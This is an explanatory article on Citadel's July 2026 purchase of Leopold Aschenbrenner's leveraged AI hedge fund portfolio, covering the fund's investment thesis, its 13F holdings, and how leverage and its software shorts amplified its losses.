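# Citadel's purchase of the Situational Awareness stock portfolio, July 2026

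## The fund, its founder, its buyer and the sale in outline

Before US stock markets opened on Thursday 30 July 2026, Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, bought most of the stock portfolio of Situational Awareness LP. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded Situational Awareness in 2024 as a hedge fund to bet on the growth of artificial intelligence. The fund had financed much of the portfolio with bank loans. When AI shares fell steeply in July, the lenders wanted more collateral, and the fund sold to repay them. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported the sale and the pressure from the banks. Aschenbrenner wrote "We let you down this month" in a letter to investors and put the fund's July loss at 67%, Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters.

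The fund did not close after the sale. Citadel had bought exchange-traded shares and related positions from it, and the fund still had about $10 billion of investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded. By November, Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors, according to a Financial Times report that Hedgeweek relayed in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. By then, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sent subpoenas to large banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) noted in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry can end without enforcement action.

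Much of the public information about these events comes from unnamed sources and from investor letters that reporters saw. Many of the published figures are second-hand, with one outlet repeating another's, and they do not always agree.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, the son of two doctors. He enrolled at Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class in 2021, at 19. Fortune reported in October 2025 that he won a grant from the economist Tyler Cowen at 17 and co-founded Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

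Through those connections, he joined the FTX Future Fund in 2022, a charity that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded through his exchange, FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, and the charity's money turned out to have come from FTX's customers. Fortune found no evidence that anyone on the charity's staff knew this. Aschenbrenner's colleagues there included Avital Balwit, who later became chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. She and Aschenbrenner married in the days after the sale to Citadel.

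In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on its new Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than the people supervising them. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the document was a brainstorming paper on safety and security, that he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, and that this was normal practice at the company. He said the real reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither side has published anything that would settle why he was dismissed or how sensitive the document was. Within weeks the team's two leaders had also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

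In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page essay, online. AI researchers use the phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but he used it for an understanding, which he credited to a few hundred people, of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) might arrive. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and expected AGI around 2027, followed by systems far beyond human ability. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview Patel released the same day, Aschenbrenner described AI as "an industrial process" that would need giant computing clusters and new power plants. Patel introduced him as a man about to launch an investment firm, with initial money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the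 technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He had no record as a fund manager, as former colleagues pointed out to Fortune.

### Citadel and Citadel Securities

Citadel is a multi-strategy hedge fund. It divides its investors' money among many teams that trade shares, bonds, commodities and other assets in different ways, so that one team's bad month doesn't have to sink the whole fund. Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* puts Citadel's assets at about $71 billion. Situational Awareness, by contrast, was a young firm with one big idea.

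The buyer in July 2026 was the hedge fund Citadel, not Citadel Securities, a market maker that Griffin also founded. The similar names cause confusion. Citadel Securities offers to buy and sell shares throughout the trading day and makes money by charging buyers slightly more than it pays sellers. It does not manage money for outside investors.

### The financial terms

A hedge fund is a private pool of money from wealthy people and institutions. Its manager can borrow, hold only a few companies and bet on falling prices more freely than a mutual fund manager can, and usually charges a yearly fee plus a share of the profits. If the fee is 2% and the share is 20%, investors whose $100 grows to $120 in a year pay $2 and roughly another $4 out of the gain, which is why reports of a fund's performance often specify "after fees".

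An investor who is long a share owns it, so someone who buys at $50 gains $10 if the price reaches $60. A short position is a bet that the price will fall. The fund borrows a share, sells it for $50, and later buys one back to return to the lender. It makes $10 if the price has dropped to $40 but loses $20 if the price has climbed to $70, and its potential loss is unlimited. Situational Awareness was long on companies such as the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix and short on software companies such as Adobe, according to a CNBC report cited in Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels*.

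Leverage is the total value of a fund's positions divided by its investors' own capital. A fund with $100 of capital that borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares has leverage of 4x, and a 10% fall in those shares costs it $40, or 40% of the capital. Not all journalists count it this way. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of "three to four times" and explains it as three to four borrowed dollars for each dollar of capital, which would make the positions four to five times the capital. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) describes leverage "as high as 4x". The same 10% fall would cost a fund 30% of its capital at 3x and 50% at 5x.

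The lender in such an arrangement is a prime broker, a bank that finances a hedge fund, carries out its trades and holds its securities as collateral. In the example, the bank lends the $300 and holds all $400 of shares, which it can sell if the fund fails to pay. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were among the lenders to Situational Awareness.

A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value. Suppose the bank requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the positions, and the $400 of shares falls to $360. The fund still owes $300, so its own money is down to $60, which is $12 short of the required $72. It can meet the call by paying in $12 of cash. If it has no cash, it must sell $60 worth of shares, five times the shortfall, and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan to get back to 20%. A forced sale is one like this, which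 a fund makes to satisfy its lenders whatever it thinks the shares are worth.

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. A call is a right to buy. If a call at $50 costs $3 and the share rises to $60, the owner makes $7 after subtracting the cost of the option. If the share never passes $50, the owner loses only the $3. A put is a right to sell, and it gains value when the share price falls.

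In a swap, a bank pays a fund any gain on a share, and the fund pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The fund doesn't own the share. With a swap on 100 shares at $50, the fund gains $500 if the price rises to $55 and loses $500 if it falls to $45. The fund puts down only a fraction of the $5,000 the shares would cost, so a swap is also a form of borrowing.

Outsiders can see some of the fund's positions in its 13F filing, a quarterly disclosure that large investment managers make to the SEC. It covers US-listed shares and some options, but leaves out short sales, most swaps and shares listed only abroad. A fund that owned $10 million of Intel and $10 million of a company listed only in Seoul, and had shorted $10 million of Adobe, would report only the Intel shares. The filing is due 45 days after the quarter ends, as the blogger kiankyars (2026) notes in *situational awareness lp*, and by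 then the manager may have sold everything on the list.

13Fs include options on US-listed shares, so Fortune (2026) went too far in saying that the filings hide derivatives, the family of contracts that includes options and swaps. Options made up most of one of this fund's filings. The finance site DaveManuel.com, in *Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), counted $13.68 billion of positions at the end of March, of which $8.46 billion were puts on semiconductor companies. Managers report an option at the value of the shares it refers to, so the $3 call above would enter the filing at $50. Neither billion-dollar figure shows how much money the fund had at stake, and the total is not a useful measure of size because it adds bets on a fall to bets on a rise.

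### How big was the fund?

Reports put the fund's "assets" at $20 billion, $24 billion or $45 billion, sometimes within the same week. Barchart, citing the Wall Street Journal in June 2026, gave a figure of more than $20 billion after a gain of roughly 270% in the year to the end of May. The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* says CNBC described the fund as managing about $24 billion when it reported the July losses. A CNBC source put the fund at about $45 billion by early July, before the losses. Roytburg calls the $45 billion "capital", while Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes it as peak assets under management.

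The reported sizes differ partly because they are from different dates and the fund was growing very fast, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Hedgeweek gives a gain of about 439% for the first half of the year, and if the fund had $20 billion at the end of May, that implies about $29 billion at the end of June. Similarly, a fund left with $10 billion after losing 67% would have started with about $30 billion. Both calculations are rough and ignore money that investors added or withdrew. But $45 billion of investors' capital would have left about $15 billion after a 67% loss. The $45 billion may include positions that the fund bought with borrowed money; CNBC's source, as Ynetnews tells it, did not specify. It is safest to cite each figure with its date and reporter, and not to subtract one from another.

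### Timeline

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes the essay, and Patel announces the coming investment firm.
- September 2024: The fund begins, by the date on its own website.
- 8 October 2025: Fortune reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion.
- 11 February 2026: The fund files its 13F for the end of 2025.
- 18 May 2026: The fund files its 13F for the end of March.
- June 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports assets of more than $20 billion.
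- 24 July 2026: The Financial Times reports the fund's gain for the first half of the year, by SpotGamma's dating.
- 29 July 2026: The fund tries to sell private stakes, then negotiates past midnight with Citadel and a rival firm, Millennium.
- 30 July 2026: Citadel buys most of the public portfolio before the market opens, and Aschenbrenner writes to his investors.
- 6 August 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports a new $400 million bet by the fund.
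- 24 August 2026: Bloomberg reports the SEC's subpoenas to banks.
- By 24 August 2026: Citadel has resold most of what it bought, according to Knab (2026), in *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits*.
- September 2026: The fund resumes trading in public markets.
- October 2026: AI shares fall sharply again.
- 17 November 2026: Hedgeweek, citing CNBC, describes the fund's holdings at the end of September.
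- 19 November 2026: Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, reports the talks about a relaunch with borrowed money.
- 24 November 2026: The trade publication Risk.net names Citadel *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), citing its handling of the portfolio.
- 26 November 2026: Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the fund's third-quarter result, from a letter that the Wall Street Journal reviewed.
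- 30 November 2026: Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports the forecast that Aschenbrenner sent investors with that result.

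## How a forecast about AI became a portfolio

One chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, reads in places like an investment plan. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had been growing about threefold a year. Aschenbrenner extended that trend to 2030 and estimated what the largest training cluster (a group of AI chips working together on one model) would need. He estimated that the cluster behind GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, cost about $500 million and drew 10 megawatts, as much as 10,000 homes. If the trend held, the largest cluster would draw 1 gigawatt by about 2026, the output of a large nuclear reactor. By about 2030 it would draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production, and cost over $1 trillion. He described these as rough calculations.

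He then considered which supplies would run short, starting with electricity. US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, existing plants had sold most of their power under long-term contracts, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He was less worried about processors, because AI chips used less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. But he expected shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, and of the packaging that joins the two. The chapter ends with a hint to investors that the effect on companies such as Nvidia and TSMC was "still not even close to fully priced in".

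That last claim matters as much as the forecast, because an investor can be right about AI and still lose money if the share price already reflects the shortage other investors expect. The fund needed undervalued companies that owned something scarce.

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune profile, quotes an investor who asked Aschenbrenner why he had chosen a hedge fund over venture capital, which buys stakes in young private companies. He answered that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets, where investors can trade large amounts quickly, would let him profit from it fully.

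### What the fund bought

SK Hynix makes high-bandwidth memory, so that purchase followed directly from the essay. Sandisk is a less obvious choice because it makes flash storage, which the chapter does not name among the bottlenecks. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), DaveManuel.com's line-by-line list of the March filing, suggests a reason: AI companies have to store their training data and saved copies of their models. The site also reports, without giving a source, that the fund's Sandisk shares had risen more than 800% from what it paid for them.

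For electricity, the fund invested in Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate power at the customer's site, so a data center doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. The cells run mainly on natural gas, which the essay had recommended as the quickest way to power large clusters in the United States.

Investing in Bitcoin miners was another way to invest in electricity. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running warehouses full of computers, and the large ones already had the grid connections that AI companies were looking for. Aschenbrenner had wondered in the essay when technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts, and the miners were a similar case. Goldman (2026) writes in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the market had begun to value miners more for their electricity and buildings than for their Bitcoin.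 The fund had invested in several that were converting their sites for AI, including Core Scientific, IREN and Riot Platforms.

CoreWeave and Nebius rent computing power to AI developers. They are close to the miners in the supply chain. CoreWeave announced in July 2025 that it would acquire Core Scientific, but the fund still owned its Core Scientific shares a year later.

Goldman concluded from the filings that the fund was betting on bottlenecks rather than on the companies that build AI models. That was a fair reading of the public portfolio, but the fund also had a private stake in Anthropic, a direct bet on a model developer. In the Bloomberg column *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) put the stake at $5 billion in August 2026. The stake was an exception to Aschenbrenner's preference for liquid markets.

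### The bets against software companies

The fund also shorted software companies, including Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* explains that the fund expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to soon take over the work that people used these products for. Newsletter writer bitfinance adds in *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* that the fund expected application companies to lose value while the infrastructure underneath them became scarcer.

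The short positions follow less directly from the essay than the purchases do. If an AI system can do an accountant's work, a business may need fewer accounting subscriptions, but Intuit could also sell it the AI system. In the essay, Aschenbrenner used an established software company to show how AI could earn one large company $100 billion a year. He imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on. The short positions also depended on the assumption that the companies the fund had picked would not succeed in selling AI to their customers in this way.

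Short positions often protect a fund when the whole market falls, but this fund's gave little protection against a loss of confidence in AI. The Free Press calls the arrangement "the opposite of a hedge". If investors came to doubt the forecast, infrastructure shares would probably fall, and software shares could rise as AI seemed less of a threat to them, so the fund could lose on both its long and short positions.

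13Fs leave out short sales, so the size of these bets is unknown. The March filing shows one small position based on the same idea, puts on $6.8 million of shares in Infosys, an Indian software services company.

### The holdings from December 2025 to June 2026

The 13F rule applies to managers with at least $100 million of the relevant securities, according to SKRC (2026), a law firm's compliance bulletin. The fund tended to use most of the 45 days allowed for filing. The SEC's index page for Situational Awareness LP's *Form 13F-HR* (2025) shows the fund filed its June 2025 holdings on 14 August, the last permitted day. It submitted its March 2026 filing on the evening of Friday 15 May, again the last day, and the SEC published it the following Monday.

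Several websites copy these filings into tables. The March and June columns below use figures from DaveManuel.com and SentiSense's *Situational Awareness*. The December column is calculated from the percentages and quarterly changes that DaveManuel.com and kiankyars list.

| Company | Business | End of December 2025 | End of March 2026 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash storage | $250 million | $724 million, plus $389 million of calls | $5.7 billion |
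| Micron | Memory chips | None | $6 million, plus $422 million of calls and $584 million of puts | $5.6 billion |
| Bloom Energy | On-site power | $876 million, plus some calls | $879 million, plus $55 million of calls | $1.9 billion |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | None | $8 million, plus $355 million of calls and $535 million of puts | $1.3 billion |
| Nebius | AI cloud | None | None | $1.2 billion |
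| CoreWeave | AI cloud | $437 million, plus $775 million of calls | $556 million, plus $141 million of calls | $745 million |
| Core Scientific | Bitcoin mining and data centers | $419 million | $389 million | $666 million |
| Total filing | | $5.5 billion | $13.7 billion | $20.2 billion |

13Radar's *Situational Awareness Lp 13F Filings* lists 29 holdings in the December filing, with the ten largest making up 88% of the total. Bloom Energy was the largest. Call options on CoreWeave and Intel made up more than a quarter of the $5.5 billion total. These options were counted at the full value of the underlying shares, so the fund had invested considerably less than $5.5 billion.

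In the first quarter of 2026 the fund sold Bloom Energy shares, but the price rose enough that the holding's value stayed about the same. It dropped the Intel calls and sold its entire positions in Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical parts for data centers. Those parts are as much a part of the AI build-out as memory is, but DaveManuel.com guesses that the two companies' share prices had already risen too far. The fund bought more of the miners, including 10.6 million shares of CleanSpark.

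By the end of June, Sandisk and Micron made up 56% of the filing by value. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) gives a figure far below SentiSense's total of $20.2 billion. The $11 billion may refer only to Sandisk and Micron, since it is close to their combined value.

Price rises and purchases both contributed to the change. Dividing value by share count gives a Sandisk price of about $635 at the end of March and $2,284 at the end of June. The 1.14 million shares that the fund owned in March gained about $1.9 billion. The other $3.1 billion of the increase came from 1.36 million additional shares, and the filings do not show what the fund paid for them. SentiSense's table has no column for options, so some of the June holdings may be calls. The fund owned 26,008,473 Core Scientific shares on both dates, so the 71% rise in their value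 came entirely from the price.

SK Hynix appears in none of these filings. Its shares traded in Korea until a $27 billion US listing on 10 July 2026, in which the fund was one of the main early buyers, according to bitfinance. After the sale to Citadel, the fund's filing for the end of September showed reported holdings 92% lower than in the June filing, according to the headline of Beren (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*.

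### The $8.46 billion of puts

The $13.68 billion total for March included $3.9 billion in ordinary shares, according to Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP 13F holdings*, and about $1.4 billion in calls. The remaining $8.46 billion was in puts, nearly all of them on chip companies and other AI hardware. The largest were on a fund that tracks the semiconductor industry ($2.04 billion), Nvidia ($1.57 billion), the cloud company Oracle ($1.07 billion) and the chip designer Broadcom ($1.01 billion).

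These figures are a poor guide to the money at stake. The Nvidia puts, for example, covered 8,992,300 shares at about $174 each, which gives the $1.57 billion in the filing. (DaveManuel.com's table labels the share count as "contracts", but a standard contract covers 100 shares.) Suppose each put gave the right to sell one share at $174 and cost the fund $10. The fund would have paid about $90 million. If Nvidia fell to $150, each put would be worth $24 when it expired, and the fund would make $14 a share, or about $126 million. If Nvidia stayed above $174, the fund would lose only the $90 million it paid.

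The $10 price is invented. 13Fs do not include what a manager paid for an option, its fixed price or its expiry date, and the cost depends heavily on the last two. If all the puts had cost the same proportion of their reported value as in the example, the fund would have spent about $485 million on them, less than 6% of the $8.46 billion reported.

The new puts also account for all of the fund's apparent growth, because of their large value on paper. The filing's total rose by 148% in three months, which DaveManuel.com calls "portfolio growth". Without the new puts, the total would have fallen from about $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion.

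Observers disagreed about why Aschenbrenner held the puts. Josh Kale, an analyst on X, thought Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Files Quarterly Investment Disclosure* listed the positions under "Chipmaker Shorts", while DaveManuel.com described them as crash insurance for a fund that remained optimistic about AI. Insurance seems more likely, because the fund also held calls on Micron and TSMC at the time, and three months later it had billions of dollars in both. It may also have wanted protection for holdings that the 13F leaves out, such as SK Hynix.

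Any puts Situational Awareness kept through the spring probably lost most of their value. Micron's share price, calculated the same way as Sandisk's, rose from about $338 to $1,160 between the two filings. SentiSense's total covers only what it calls "equity value", so it is unclear what happened to the puts.

### How much came from gains and how much from new money

The fund started with about $225 million in late 2024, according to DaveManuel.com. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by that October. The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of over $20 billion in June 2026, and CNBC reported a disputed peak of $45 billion in July.

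According to The Free Press, the Journal also reported a gain of 1,000% since the fund opened. If the 2026 gains of 270% through May and 439% through June are both after fees, $100 invested on 1 January grew to $370 by the end of May and $539 by the end of June, a gain of about 46% in June alone.

The 439% gain is consistent with a later disclosure. In *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, a Chinese report on the investor letter about the July loss, 张 writes that the fund was still up about 80% for the year. A 67% loss would have reduced the $539 to $178, a gain of 78% on the original $100.

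Most of the fund's $20 billion must have come from money that investors added after the start and the profits on that money, because a gain of 1,000% turns $225 million into only about $2.5 billion. Much of the added money seems to have arrived late. If the fund had still managed only $1.5 billion at the end of 2025, a 270% gain would have brought it to about $5.6 billion by the end of May. To reach $20 billion with that gain and no new money in 2026, it would have needed about $5.4 billion at the start of the year.

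These are rough estimates, since the October figure was a minimum and the $20 billion may include borrowing. An April 2026 regulatory disclosure, reproduced in Hedge Funds List's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, gives $9.3 billion of gross assets, which does not subtract debt.

DaveManuel.com gives a more exact split, attributing 32.5% of the growth in the first quarter of 2026 to new money and the rest to rising prices. It cites "the firm's own breakdown" but does not identify the document. The split is hard to believe because the growth it divides was an increase in the 13F total that came from the puts. The fund was still looking for money in July. Brown writes that the letter announcing the 439% gain had a postscript suggesting that it was a good time to invest more, and The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* gives the deadline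 as 1 August.

Part of the fund's early record may have been luck. At the end of March 2025, calls on $459 million of Intel shares made up nearly half of its 13F filing. Intel's share price rose that summer after the US government invested in the company, and Nvidia later bought a $5 billion stake. Neither investment followed from the essay's argument about computing and power.

### The investors and the followers

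The known investors include the Collisons, Friedman, Gross and Graham Duncan, a veteran investor in hedge funds who put in his own money and became an adviser to the fund. Duncan told Goldman for the 2025 profile that Aschenbrenner and his director of research, the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, were insiders building an investment firm around their own view of AI. A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund, and described the other investors only as West Coast founders, family offices, institutions and endowments. The April 2026 disclosure lists 81 owners and a minimum investment of $5 million.

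Many more people followed the fund from outside. Duncan traced its reputation to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model and AI shares fell. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been tracking DeepSeek, thought the market had overreacted, and bought. A large technology fund reportedly kept its holdings after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

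By 2026, investors were searching his filings for shares to buy, according to The Free Press. The trade site Hedge Fund Alpha said the March 13F was probably the most followed of the quarter. Within hours of the 13F's release, *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), from the Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, offered readers a calculator for approximating the portfolio.

Followers who bought the same shares would have helped push up their prices and the fund's reported returns. They would also have made a fall more dangerous, since they might sell when Aschenbrenner sold. The effect would be strongest in small companies, where the fund already owned a large stake. The fund had filed a Schedule 13D on Core Scientific, a form for investors who hold more than 5% of a company, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Situational Awareness LP SEC EDGAR Filings*.

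Copying the filing did not reproduce the fund, because the filing showed holdings that were at least six weeks old and left out SK Hynix and all short positions. A follower who bought only the listed shares also missed the puts. Equibles' *Situational Awareness Partners LP* calculated that such a copy would have gained 13.9% in roughly the first month after the March filing came out, against 2.1% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but would at one point have been 16% below its peak.

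Investors copying the filings plausibly crowded into the same shares, but nobody has published an estimate of how much money they put in. Other investors had chosen those shares independently. Brown writes that in South Korea, loans for buying shares reached a record 38 trillion won (about $26 billion) in June, as small investors borrowed to buy SK Hynix, Samsung and other memory companies.

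## How borrowing multiplied the gains and the losses

Like the small investors in Seoul, the fund had bought memory shares with borrowed money. Its leverage and its lenders' terms determined how far prices could fall before the lenders demanded cash, and before the fund lost all its capital. A short calculation of these limits also provides a check on the leverage figures in the press, at least one of which cannot be right.

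### Leverage and margin calls

Take a fund with capital of 1 and leverage L. It has positions worth L and owes its lenders L − 1. If prices fall by a fraction d, the positions are worth L(1 − d) and the debt stays the same. Ignoring interest, the capital left is

L(1 − d) − (L − 1) = 1 − Ld

At 4x, a 25% fall removes all of the capital.

Lenders act before that point. Suppose they require capital of at least a share m of the positions. After the fall, capital is (1 − Ld) / (L(1 − d)) of the positions. Setting that equal to m and solving for d gives the largest fall the fund can take without a margin call:

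d = (1 − mL) / (L(1 − m))

With L = 4 and m = 15%, this is 0.40 / 3.40, so the margin call comes after a fall of about 12%. The fund's lenders have not published their terms, so the 15% is illustrative, but it is probably close to the actual figure. According to NDTV's syndicated news report *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI*, some banks offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital. A fund that borrowed that much would hold positions worth five to six times its capital, so its own money would make up only 17% to 20% of their value from the start.

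| Leverage | Loss of capital from a 10% fall | Fall that brings a margin call, if m = 15% | Fall that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20% | 41% | 50% |
| 3x | 30% | 22% | 33% |
| 4x | 40% | 12% | 25% |
| 5x | 50% | 6% | 20% |

Moving from 3x to 4x increases the gains by a third, but it nearly halves the fall the fund can take before a margin call. Lenders can also trigger a call sooner by raising the margin requirement, m. At 4x, a requirement of 20% would trigger the call after a fall of about 6%, and at 25% any fall would trigger it.

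Once prices fall past the trigger, the required sales grow quickly. After a 15% fall, the 4x fund has positions of 3.40 and capital of 0.40, but its lenders require capital of 0.51. If it has no spare cash, it must sell positions worth 0.73 to bring its capital back to 15% of its positions. That is more than a fifth of its remaining portfolio, after a fall only three percentage points past the trigger.

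Rising prices create a less obvious danger if a fund borrows more to keep its leverage constant. If prices rise 25%, the 4x fund's positions grow from 4 to 5 and its capital from 1 to 2, so its leverage drops to 2.5x. To get back to 4x, it has to borrow another 3 and buy more shares at the higher price, which brings its positions to 8 and its debt to 6. If prices then fall 20%, back to where they began, the positions are worth 6.4 and the fund has 0.4 left, a loss of 60% of its original capital. If it had not borrowed more after the rise, it would have broken even.

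There are signs that Situational Awareness was adding to its borrowing in this way. NDTV reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the fund was looking for more banks to finance its bets as some of its positions reached record highs. The fund also more than doubled the number of Sandisk shares it held between March and June, though its filings do not show how it paid for the additional shares.

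The fund's July loss is better evidence of how much it borrowed than its 439% gain in the first half of the year. Sandisk and Micron shares both more than tripled in the second quarter alone, so a fund with enough of them could have made much of that gain without borrowing.

Rajat Baijal, who teaches risk management part-time at Columbia University, argues in *The Situational Awareness Collapse* that leverage did not start the fund's losses but "transformed a manageable price correction into a forced liquidation". "Manageable" understates the correction. Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave each fell between 27% and 54% in July, according to SpotGamma, a company that sells options data. An investor who had bought only those four stocks without borrowing would have lost heavily. But no lender could have forced that investor to sell, so Baijal's main point, that borrowing took away the fund's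 option to wait, still holds.

### Why the short positions did not help

Hedgeweek lists Situational Awareness among the funds that try to control their exposure with short positions, options or unrelated investments. Whether short positions control exposure depends on why prices fall.

A simple model shows the difference. Let M be the movement of the stock market as a whole. Let A be the effect of a change in investors' confidence in AI, which pushes infrastructure shares up and software shares down by the same amount when confidence rises, and does the reverse when it falls. Infrastructure shares then return M + A and software shares M − A. A fund that owns X of infrastructure and is short Y of software makes

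X(M + A) − Y(M − A) = (X − Y)M + (X + Y)A

The short positions subtract from the fund's exposure to the market and add to its exposure to AI.

Suppose a fund has $100 of capital, owns $200 of infrastructure shares and is short $100 of software shares. These amounts are invented because Situational Awareness's short positions are not public.

| Event | Infrastructure shares | Software shares | Result on shares owned | Result on short positions | Total |
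|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole market falls | −20% | −20% | −$40 | +$20 | −$20 |
| Confidence in AI falls | −20% | +20% | −$40 | −$20 | −$60 |
| Confidence in AI rises | +20% | −20% | +$40 | +$20 | +$60 |

The short positions halve the loss in an ordinary crash, but they raise it from $40 to $60 if investors lose confidence in AI. A risk report that subtracted the short positions from the shares owned would show $100 of exposure on $100 of capital, as if the fund had no leverage. But both sides lose money when confidence in AI falls, so the fund's exposure to AI sentiment is the sum of the two, or three times its capital.

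July resembled the second row of the table, but with larger numbers. Most of the AI shares the fund favored fell more than 30% in two weeks, and the software companies it had shorted rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press. Moves of 30% would have cost the invented fund $90 of its $100. Baijal notes that the broader S&P 500 stayed near its record high. The Nasdaq 100, which has a larger share of technology companies, dropped more than 10% by SpotGamma's account, which helped the short positions a little, but far less than needed.

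Baijal describes the two sides of the portfolio as bets on one factor, AI sentiment, "expressed from opposite directions", and this seems right. He is less exact when he writes that long and short positions form a hedge only if they are uncorrelated under stress. Uncorrelated positions diversify a portfolio, but a hedge should make money when the rest of the portfolio loses it. For the hedge to work, the software shares needed to fall along with the chip shares.

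He also warns that correlations can approach one in a crisis, with all prices falling together. That would have helped this fund, because its short positions would have paid off. Its problem was that the two groups of shares moved apart, which a test based on past market crashes might well have missed. Baijal's remedy does cover this case, because he wants risk managers to ask what happens if their assumptions about volatility, correlation and ease of selling all fail together. He contrasts this with value at risk, a common measure that uses past prices to estimate a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed.

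The puts on chip companies in the March filing were a more suitable hedge than the software shorts, since a put on Nvidia gains value when Nvidia falls. It is an advantage that the puts depended on the same factor as the shares the fund owned, though SpotGamma criticizes them for it. SpotGamma's stronger objection is that the fund's holdings fell two to four times as much as the shares underlying the puts. If a holding falls 40% while the chip index falls 10%, a put on an equal amount of the index can make up at most about a quarter of the loss.

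If the fund still had the March puts in July, the spring rise in chip shares may also have left their strike prices too far below the market to help. A 54% fall from Micron's price at the end of June, the worst in SpotGamma's range, would have left the shares at about $534. That was still well above their March price, so a put giving the right to sell at the March price would have expired worthless.

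### The Kelly criterion

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR Capital Management, summed up the lesson in The Free Press as "You never go full Kelly." He was referring to a formula that John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published in 1956 for how much to stake on a favorable bet.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who wants the highest expected winnings should stake everything on every toss. But the first tails would then take all the gambler's money, and the chance of surviving ten tosses is only 0.6%. Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets, which for this coin is 20% of whatever the gambler has at the time.

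The version for shares uses four quantities. The expected yearly return is μ, the interest rate is r, and the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) is σ. The fraction of capital invested is f, and a value above 1 means borrowing, so here f is the leverage. Capital then grows over the long run at the rate

r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2

The middle term is the reward for investing. The last term is the loss caused by volatility, which occurs because gains and losses compound. An investor who gains 10% and then loses 10% ends with 99% of the original money. At 4x leverage, the same price movements give a 40% gain and a 40% loss, which leaves 84%. Four times the leverage produces sixteen times the loss, which is why the formula squares f.

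Growth is greatest where one more unit of leverage adds as much cost as reward, which happens at

f = (μ − r) / σ²

Suppose the fund's shares had a volatility of 60%, or a typical daily move of nearly 4%. Then σ² is 0.36, and leverage of 4x is the best choice only if μ − r is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The investor must expect the shares to return 144% a year more than the interest rate. At a volatility of 80%, the figure is 256%.

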